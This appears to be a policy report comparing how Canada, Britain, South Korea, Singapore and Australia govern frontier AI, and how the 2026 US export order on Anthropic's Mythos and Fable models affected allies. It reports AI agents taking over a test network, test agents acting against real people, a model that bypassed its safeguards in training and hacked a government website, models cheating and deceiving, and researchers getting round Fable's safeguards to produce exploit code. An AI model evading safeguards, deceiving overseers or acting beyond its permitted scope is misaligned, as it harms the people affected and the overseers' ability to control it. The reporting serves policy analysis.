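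The fictional company did sensitive research and kept its corporate, management and research systems apart. Each agent started without a login on a computer connected to the network. The testers gave it only a goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account for the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

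| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | US$168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | US$429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model | None | | |

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be lower. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated as in the Canadian institute's blog post, runs from about 76 to 100 per cent, and even a 76 per cent success rate would worry a network's owner.

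The test conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, as if they had already got past the outer defences. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a network from inside, but weak evidence that they could get in from outside or go unnoticed by a competent security team.

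Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result immediately, advising organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier and warning that models anyone can download would probably have similar abilities during 2027. The institute had also shared its findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. But OpenAI alone decided when to release GPT-6.2 Astra, and had put it on sale two weeks earlier. The company said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards.

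Repeated testing also shows ministers how fast abilities are growing. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, that is the difference between task length nearly tripling and growing more than fivefold.

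In August, the AI Security Institute reported that during one such test, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In a letter to Burnham on November 30, the institute's leaders also warned that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. More money would not solve this problem. The leaders plan to publish draft standards on monitoring and risk management, according to Inc. Russia, but the standards will be voluntary.

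ControlAI's British campaign asks Labour to keep the promise it made before the 2024 election to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, has called for legal powers to back up the government's testing. Stuart Harvey, who runs Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The government has expanded its own institute, as industry requested, which gives developers expert testing at public expense, but it has not passed the law that would impose duties on them.

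### South Korea passed a law and postponed the fines

South Korea's National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after the ruling and opposition parties reached an agreement, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The Act gave both parties a reason to vote for it because it supports the AI industry as well as regulating it, whereas Canada's AIDA contained only regulation.

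The Act applies to companies that develop AI or use it to provide services, the law firm Shin & Kim explains. Their duties depend on the kind of system:

- High-impact AI could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields that the Act lists, such as health care, energy, hiring and lending.
- Generative AI carries duties of transparency. Companies must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and label what it produces.
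- High-performance AI means very large models, which carry extra safety duties.

AI that serves only national defence or security is exempt, much as it would have been under AIDA.

Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-impact in Korea. Its provider must be able to explain a ranking and the main criteria behind it, and to summarize the training data. The provider also needs a plan to protect users, a way for people to supervise the system and step in, and records of its safety measures. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that companies must "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they build such a system into a product. The Canadian government's amendments to AIDA would have been stricter, requiring the maker to test its safeguards before the first sale.

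A model counts as high-performance if its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

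Under Article 32, the developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, have a system for dealing with safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that both sets of duties would apply to a very large model used for hiring.

AIDA had no threshold like Korea's, which is based on the amount of computing used to train a model. Companies can apply it easily because they know how much they used. But it is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, and an agent may also do better when given more computing after training.

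South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $30,000, according to Park (2026). Under AIDA, a large company could have faced at least $10 million. The Korean ministry can order a company to correct or stop a violation, but the penalty for ignoring the order is the same small fine. A company the size of OpenAI could pay it and continue the violation, though it would be defying the government of a large market.

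Even these fines are mostly on hold. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, which it opened for comment in November 2025. Some respondents wanted it to suspend the duties as well, but the ministry refused, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The US International Trade Administration says the ministry is also generally deferring investigations during 2026, except after serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Ordinary fines could therefore begin in January 2027 at the earliest.

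Critics doubt that South Korea's government wants to enforce its AI law. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that compare the effect of the grace period to a "regulatory moratorium", and argues that the decree also narrows the law's reach. The government also renamed the oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee.

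From the start, Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, had sought bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and better remedies for people it harms. They did not get the bans. Businesses had wanted the duties suspended and instead got at least a year without ordinary fines.

The Act requires foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google to name a representative in Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. This is a practical advantage that does not depend on large fines, because a Korean minister can contact someone in the country whose duties are set out in law. After Tumbler Ridge, Solomon had to summon OpenAI's executives and rely on their promises.

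### Singapore offers tests and brings rivals together

Singapore has published voluntary frameworks and tools since its first national AI strategy in 2019, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*. They come mainly from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that both regulates and promotes the digital economy. Singapore also has binding rules on some narrower subjects, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections.

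IMDA launched its best-known tool, AI Verify, in 2022 and later made the code public. A company uses the software to test its own AI system for fairness and robustness, and answers questions about how it manages that system. The tool produces a report but sets no pass mark. A second kit, Project Moonshot, tests language models. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, because a general test of a model is poor evidence of how the model will behave in a specific application, such as a hospital's software.

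In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for AI agents, the first of its kind in the world, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, using technical controls, and promoting responsible use.

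Suppose a shipping company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. It would first decide whether the task suits an agent and limit what the agent can do, perhaps to small payments to approved accounts. It would name the people responsible and require one of them to approve riskier steps, such as paying a new supplier. It would test the agent before using it and monitor it afterwards. Employees would learn what the agent can do and how to spot its mistakes.

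Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even if they bought the agents from someone else, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The shipping company could not blame the software for paying a fraudster, so it has a reason to follow the advice. The framework helps much less with loss of control, because a company that buys an agent can limit its permissions, but only the developer can change how the underlying model is trained.

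Singapore's government agencies led this work, with help from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM, which joined a foundation that develops AI Verify. Campaign groups played little visible part, which is unsurprising in a country that one party has governed since 1959. Canadian advocates can therefore learn little from Singapore about how to influence a government.

Singapore's diplomacy is more relevant to Canadian advocates. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American AI companies and leading Chinese universities. Bengio was among the main contributors. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control them after deployment. Its premise resembles Hinton's argument to Canadian senators that even rivals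 gain from sharing ways to keep AI under control.

The participants agreed only on what to study, which is much easier than agreeing on what to forbid, and they did not commit their governments to anything, but Singapore did get American and Chinese researchers to work on the same text. Singapore cooperates closely with the US military without being a treaty ally, and its largest trading partner is China, so it is a more plausible neutral host than Canada.

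### Australia decided against an AI law

Australia came close to Canada's original plan. In September 2024 its industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory rules for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. Husic lost the post after the 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged ministers to pause the proposal. According to *Australia's AI Future* (2025), the national AI plan of December 2025 avoided strict new laws after a report warned that regulation could cost the economy billions.

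Australia's national AI plan relies on laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and other subjects that apply whether or not a company uses AI. It also aims to attract investment and spread the use of AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025). This approach spares companies a second set of rules and lets existing regulators act immediately. But most of these laws apply once someone has used a product or suffered harm, so they don't specifically require developers to test a frontier model beforehand.

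That weakness became clear in 2026, when a rogue OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Consumer law was little help because the model was still in training and nobody in Australia had bought it.

The AI Safety Institute was the plan's main new protection. Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, said it fulfilled a commitment Australia made in Seoul in May 2024, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. He expected it to open in early 2026, more than a year after Canada's opened. The institute is part of the same department. It tests new models, helps regulators respond to new risks, and works on international rules. It is also supposed to advise the government on where laws need updating, according to Information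 Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, so the decision against an AI law may not be final.

Officials gave priority to hiring technical experts who could begin assessing frontier models, according to planning papers released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, described the institute as "a national testing capability" and said that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, welcomed the change of tone but called for more ambition.

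Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group, asked the parties in the 2025 election for a safety institute and an AI act. Australia got the institute, which Microsoft, trade unions and academics all welcomed, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. It is difficult to credit the campaign, because the government had already promised in Seoul to create one. Australia did not get the act, which would have needed more persuasion.

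Australia has no general AI law, but it began regulating companion chatbots before Canada did. Its eSafety Commissioner, a regulator of the kind that Canada's Bill C-34 would create, can demand information from online services, and in 2025 used that power on companies that sell AI companions. Industry codes under Australia's online safety law now also require AI companion services to protect children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

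### The five countries side by side

The table converts budgets to Canadian dollars at rounded rates of $1.85 to the pound and 92 cents to the Australian dollar. It leaves out the extra money Canada and Britain promised their institutes in 2026.

| Country | Binding AI law | Institute budget a year, and per person | Power to compel information | Pre-release access | Main diplomatic initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
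| Canada | No general law; a directive for federal departments | $10 million; 24 cents | None for the institute; Bill C-34 would create one for chatbots | No general access; a testing agreement with Cohere | Technology stability board |
| Britain | No general law | $111 million; $1.59 | None for the institute | Yes, when developers agree | Manchester Compact |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | No comparable figure | The ministry can investigate, but mostly defers this in 2026 | Not required by the Act | AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 |
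| Singapore | No general law; voluntary frameworks | No comparable figure | None under the frameworks | Not required | *Singapore Consensus* |
| Australia | No general law | About $7 million; 25 cents | The eSafety Commissioner, for online services | Not required | None as prominent; supports the Norwegian-Finnish appeal |

The calculations for Canada and Britain use populations of about 41.5 million and 70 million:

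- Canada: $50 million ÷ 5 years = $10 million a year, and $10 million ÷ 41.5 million people = $0.24.
- Britain: £60 million × 1.85 = $111 million a year, and $111 million ÷ 70 million people = $1.59.

On these figures, Britain spends between six and seven times as much per person as Canada. The new money would narrow the gap. If Canada spread its extra $50 million over five years and Britain spread its extra £120 million over four, Canada's figure would double to 48 cents and Britain's would rise to $2.38, about five times as much.

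Canada's budget goes largely to outside researchers, while Britain's pays for a large team of government testers. Australia's institute has A$29.9 million, assumed in the table to cover four years, the usual period in Australian budgets. The Korean and Singaporean institutes belong to larger research organisations, so their costs are hard to separate.

Spending per person measures a country's effort rather than how much work its institute can do. Testing a frontier model costs the same in Australia, with 28 million people, as in Britain, with 70 million, so a smaller country needs to spend more per person to do the same work. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* proposes up to A$100 million a year for Australia's institute. That would be about $3.30 per person, twice Britain's figure, but still less than Britain spends in total.

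The legal powers are also hard to compare. A ministry holds them in South Korea and an online safety regulator holds them in Australia, while neither country's safety institute has them. Britain also has an online safety regulator, Ofcom, which can demand information from some chatbot services but has no general power over frontier models.

### What Canada lacks, and what it has

Britain's institute has published detailed test results on some of the newest American models. Canada's institute has published nothing comparable, and its review of OpenAI remains private. British testers got access to the models without a law requiring it. Developers probably cooperate because the British institute has enough skilled people to find problems they would want to fix. Canada could hire such people without waiting for Parliament.

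South Korea legally requires developers of very large models to manage risks and report to the government. The fines are very small, but legislators can raise them more easily than they can pass a new law. Canada has no such law to amend. The Korean ministry's first decisions after the grace period will be a better test of the law than anything so far.

Singapore has tools that companies can use without a lawyer. It also has a research agenda that Chinese scientists helped write, while Carney's proposed board still lacks China's support. Australia's online safety regulator is already working on chatbots, which Canada's proposed commission might not start doing until 2028.

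Canada is ahead in other ways. Since 2020, federal departments have had to publish an impact assessment before they automate decisions about people, while Korea asks companies only to try to assess how their AI affects people. If Parliament passes Bill C-34, companies that break its chatbot rules could face penalties far above Korea's maximum.

Canada has also invested an unusually large sum, $150 million, in LawZero's different design for AI. That is about three times the size of the British-led Alignment Project, which had over £27 million by early 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, so a company whose models the British institute tests also helps fund its research programme. Britain's closest equivalent to LawZero is a £59 million (about $109 million) programme on AI with mathematical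 safety guarantees, for which Bengio has served as scientific director. That programme funds many teams, so it would lose less if one design failed.

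## What the large AI powers control: the case of access to Claude Mythos

Canada, Britain and Australia depend on American companies for most of the frontier models their experts examine. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreigners from using two of those models. Canada's cyber defence agency had received an earlier version ten days before.

### From the announcement to the export order

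Anthropic announced the earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than human security experts, so it offered access to only about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use the model to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

Solomon met Anthropic a week later. He called the limited release "the responsible path", according to Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026). He also said Canada's institutions could withstand any threat from the model, as Osman and Hemmadi reported in *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* (2026). That was hard to know, because the government could not yet run Mythos against its own systems. Being American did not guarantee access either,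 since the main US civilian cyber agency also lacked the model in April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

On June 2 Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 organisations. The Canadian government got access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The new partners came from every Five Eyes country and from other countries, including France, Germany, India and Japan, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*.

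Earlier users had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered severe. Anthropic expected rivals to make equally powerful models widely available within six to 12 months, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The advantage of early access would therefore be temporary.

On June 9 Anthropic released two newer models built on the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The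 law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

The two sides disagree about why it happened. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to The Peak's *Anthropic model shutdown highlights Canadian tech risks*.

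US officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5 (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). That fear would explain a ban on foreigners better than the trick Amazon discovered, which Americans could also have used.

More than 100 American institutions had access to Mythos 5 again from June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable became available worldwide again the next day. But the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*.

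### What happened to Canada's access

Canada lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, like everyone else. Whether its cyber centre also lost Mythos is unclear.

The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Canada had Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that its other models were not affected, and two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed they still had the preview. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to join the programme when it learned it would not get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Australian agencies, which received the preview at about the same time as Canada, were still without Mythos in early July.

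| User | Before the order | While the order applied | By September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Mythos Preview | Not public | Not public |
| Australian agencies | Mythos Preview | No access | Still none in early July; nothing later is public |
| ENISA | An offer, with terms under negotiation | Offer withdrawn | Mythos 5, but not the newer 5.1 |
| British AI Security Institute | Had tested the original Mythos | Not public | Reportedly not given Mythos 5.1 |
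| Cisco and Dragos | Mythos Preview | Kept it | No change reported |

On July 2, Riehl asked Anthropic and the cyber centre whether Canada had access to Mythos again. Neither had answered when *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban* (2026) was published, and neither is known to have answered since. Solomon himself had announced Mythos to reporters, although a security agency has reason to keep quiet about its tools.

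Canadians have some reason to want an answer. On December 1 the government said that an AI-assisted attack appeared to have breached its military export system, and that it might take some public websites offline to install security patches (Nichols, 2026, *AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached Canada’s military export system, government says*). The cyber centre wanted Mythos so it could find software flaws before attackers do, though nobody has shown that the model would have stopped this attack.

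The September column comes from *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard. Its information about Britain comes from one unnamed person. The EU had waited more than three months since Anthropic's first offer, and the wait used up at least a quarter of the head start. Canada, with less than a tenth of the EU's population, had received access first. In June, until Washington intervened, access depended more on Anthropic's trust in a cyber agency than on the size of a market.

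### What the United States controls

The US government can give orders to the leading developers because they are American companies. It also controls who may buy the chips used to train their models. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

US policy has moved both toward and away from regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for less regulation and for selling American AI to allies. An executive order of June 2, 2026, addressed the security of advanced models and created a clearinghouse for software flaws. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic agreed to give US agencies expanded access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release. OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of government concerns. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)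 described the result as an ad hoc licensing regime under a president who had promised deregulation.

An earlier American rule treated Canada much better. In January 2025, the Biden administration proposed worldwide controls on chips and the most advanced models, but largely exempted 18 close allies, including Canada. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. The June 2026 order exempted nobody, covering "all foreign persons" and every destination, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls On Software, Transfers In The Cloud, And Artificial Intelligence*.

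The order also hurt the United States. Parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). That harm may be one reason the controls lasted less than three weeks, but the Canadian government would be unwise to count on it next time, because the next order could exempt Americans from the start.

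### What the European Union and China control

The EU's power comes from its market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers have had to document such models and publish a summary of their training data.

The Act sets stricter rules for the most capable models. It presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. Their developers must test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. From August 2026, the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Canada's failed AI Act would have set similar fines, but would not have given the government a comparable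 right to test models itself.

This law did little to help ENISA because it applies when a company wants to sell in Europe. In this case, the company had held back the model, and Washington then banned its export. A Commission spokesperson said in July that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" with the Americans. Even if the EU holds to that position, it may still have to ask for access.

China is less exposed to an American order because it has strong developers of its own. It requires companies to submit public chatbots that could influence opinion for a security assessment and to register their algorithms. Since September 2025, it has also required them to label AI-generated content. Abroad, it promotes open models and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

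Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and no government can switch off a copy already running on someone else's computers. Anthropic's tests give a small example of how this affects export controls. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. The flaws were simple, so the result does not show that Kimi is a substitute for Mythos.

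It does suggest that countries that lose access to American models could fall back on Chinese ones. Geist rejects this option for Canada in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* (2026), calling reliance on Chinese AI a "non-starter". A cyber agency would hesitate to examine secret networks with a model whose training it could not inspect, but a hospital that used a downloaded copy to check its own website would run a smaller risk.

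### The case for acting together

Carney made the general case for middle-power coalitions at Davos in January 2026. He argued that a country that negotiates alone with a much stronger one does so from weakness, and that such countries end up competing to be the most accommodating. If they act together, the stronger country cannot play them off against each other.

Discussing the June order, Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He compared dependence on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis, and called for "redundancy and diversity" (Dayanc, 2026, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*).

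Europe's experience partly supports him. While ENISA waited for Mythos, the EU could use a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. A second supplier is good protection against one company's refusal, but not against the US government if both suppliers are American.

A pooled market has a similar weakness, since it puts pressure on companies, but the June order came from a government. Foreign demand may still have had an indirect effect. Anthropic had filed on June 1 to go public and had a strong reason to get its foreign customers back. It negotiated with officials daily until the controls ended. But its American customers had lost Fable too, so it would have fought the order even if it had sold nothing abroad.

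Supply chains look like a better way to put pressure on Washington. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI computers need. China has shown that this kind of pressure can work. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. After China announced broad export limits on them in October 2025, it reached a truce with the United States in which Washington suspended some of its own restrictions.

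America's allies did not take similar action in June 2026. The EU and several European governments signed Pax Silica, a US-led agreement to secure AI supply chains and minerals, in the same month that Washington cut off their access to the models. China could act alone and was willing to face retaliation. A coalition would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to take that risk together, and all three rely on the United States for their defence.

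The sceptics' other prediction, that middle powers will be divided, also fits the facts. Each government had its own arrangement with Anthropic, and no group is known to have bargained for access together. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments had concluded they would join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't". This policy is sensible for each country but does not require them to cooperate.

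Research may offer more, because the dispute over Fable was partly about evidence. Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when a way around a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. It has proposed asking how much the method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would add little to existing tools, because weaker models did just as well.

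A company should not grade its own failures. Safety institutes in Canada, Britain, Japan and elsewhere could agree on a scale for grading them and apply it to the same evidence. A technology stability board might also take on this kind of work. Omran Sharaf, a foreign ministry official in the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners wanted to apply similar standards rather than have a standard imposed on them. A shared assessment would not bind Washington, but it could make a broad ban harder to defend or give allies good reason to support one.

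The British case is a reason not to expect too much from this. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but it reportedly still did not get Mythos 5.1 in September. Its testers' skill got them access earlier than most, but did not entitle them to keep it.

Neutral convening would have been the least useful in June. The order took effect at once, and no conference could have met in time.

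### What Canada could bargain with

After the shutdown, some Canadians wanted guaranteed access to American models and others wanted to depend on them less, according to Rieger and Soltys' *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026). Cohere's Aidan Gomez called the shutdown a "massive wake-up call", a message that could also help Cohere, a Canadian developer, sell its models.

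Geist is in the first group. He thinks Canada cannot outspend the American companies, that many organisations cannot rely on open models alone, and that a middle-power approach could leave Canada a "middling power in AI". He wants Ottawa to bring up access in trade talks, and he thinks Canadian firms should face the same security requirements as American ones. If Washington refuses, he wants Canada to ask for access before other allies.

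The first request is better because under it, the June ban would have applied to Canadians only if it also applied to Americans. The second would have Canada join the competition between allies that Carney warned about at Davos. It might work for Canada, but only until another country made a better offer.

Canada is also weakest in trade talks. More than 70 per cent of its exports go to the United States, which has said it will not renew the North American trade agreement in its present form. Carney wants to double exports to other countries within ten years. If exports to the United States stayed the same while the other 30 per cent doubled, the United States would still buy about 54 per cent of Canada's exports. New agreements will help only slowly. According to NetNewsLedger's *Canada advances Asian trade deals as Microsoft and air travel recover* (2026), Canada finished talks with the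 Philippines in November and nearly finished with ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian countries, but expects to sign only in 2027.

Energy should be an advantage for Canada, because AI companies need so much. Anthropic is the client for a planned $10-billion data centre in Nova Scotia, according to The Logic's *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*. A province could ask for something in return for the power, such as computing time for its researchers, but it could not get a dependable promise of access to the models, because Washington may forbid that access. The American off switch is also an investment risk for provinces that are betting on the industry, according to Hogg (2026) in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*.

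Canada has already tried using electricity as a threat. In March 2025, Ontario responded to tariffs by putting a 25 per cent surcharge on the power it sold to three American states. The next day Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminum, and Ontario suspended the surcharge within hours.

Restricting mineral exports would probably draw the same response. Canada is a major supplier of uranium to American reactors, and a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, is one of the few Western sources of germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cable. But Canada doesn't dominate any mineral the way China dominates rare earths. Ottawa can restrict exports by law, yet the provinces own most of the resources and do not always agree. Alberta refused to sign a joint federal-provincial statement in January 2025 because limits on energy exports were still under discussion.

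Talent is harder to use as leverage, because people choose where to work. The June order may have helped Canada a little here, since it barred foreign researchers from models that their own American employer had built. Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer in Edmonton, has founded a lab to try to build AGI using very little electricity, according to Rieger's *Which LLMs are secretly Canadian?*. Anthropic is giving Canadian researchers $10 million in Claude credits. A technology executive quoted in the same newsletter doubted the credits' usefulness, because Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Researchers who rely on the credits would also risk losing access under the next American order.

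Canada's best argument for access is shared defence. Geist notes that the United States relies on Canada for intelligence and for the defence of North American airspace, so a vulnerable Canadian network also puts the United States at risk. But even this argument has limits. *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026), published by CIPS, a research centre at the University of Ottawa, reports that Canada faced a threat of removal from the alliance in 2025 because it would not give in to Trump's tariffs.

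A narrow request would suit that argument better than a request for a general right to American AI. Canada could ask that any future order exempt the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, or at least give them notice. In June, Washington made exceptions for selected American organisations within two weeks. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) reports that the five countries' security ministers made AI and national security one of their priorities in August, which gives Canada a forum for the request. Companies, hospitals and universities, which make up most of the Canadian users who lost Fable in June, would still have no assurance of access.
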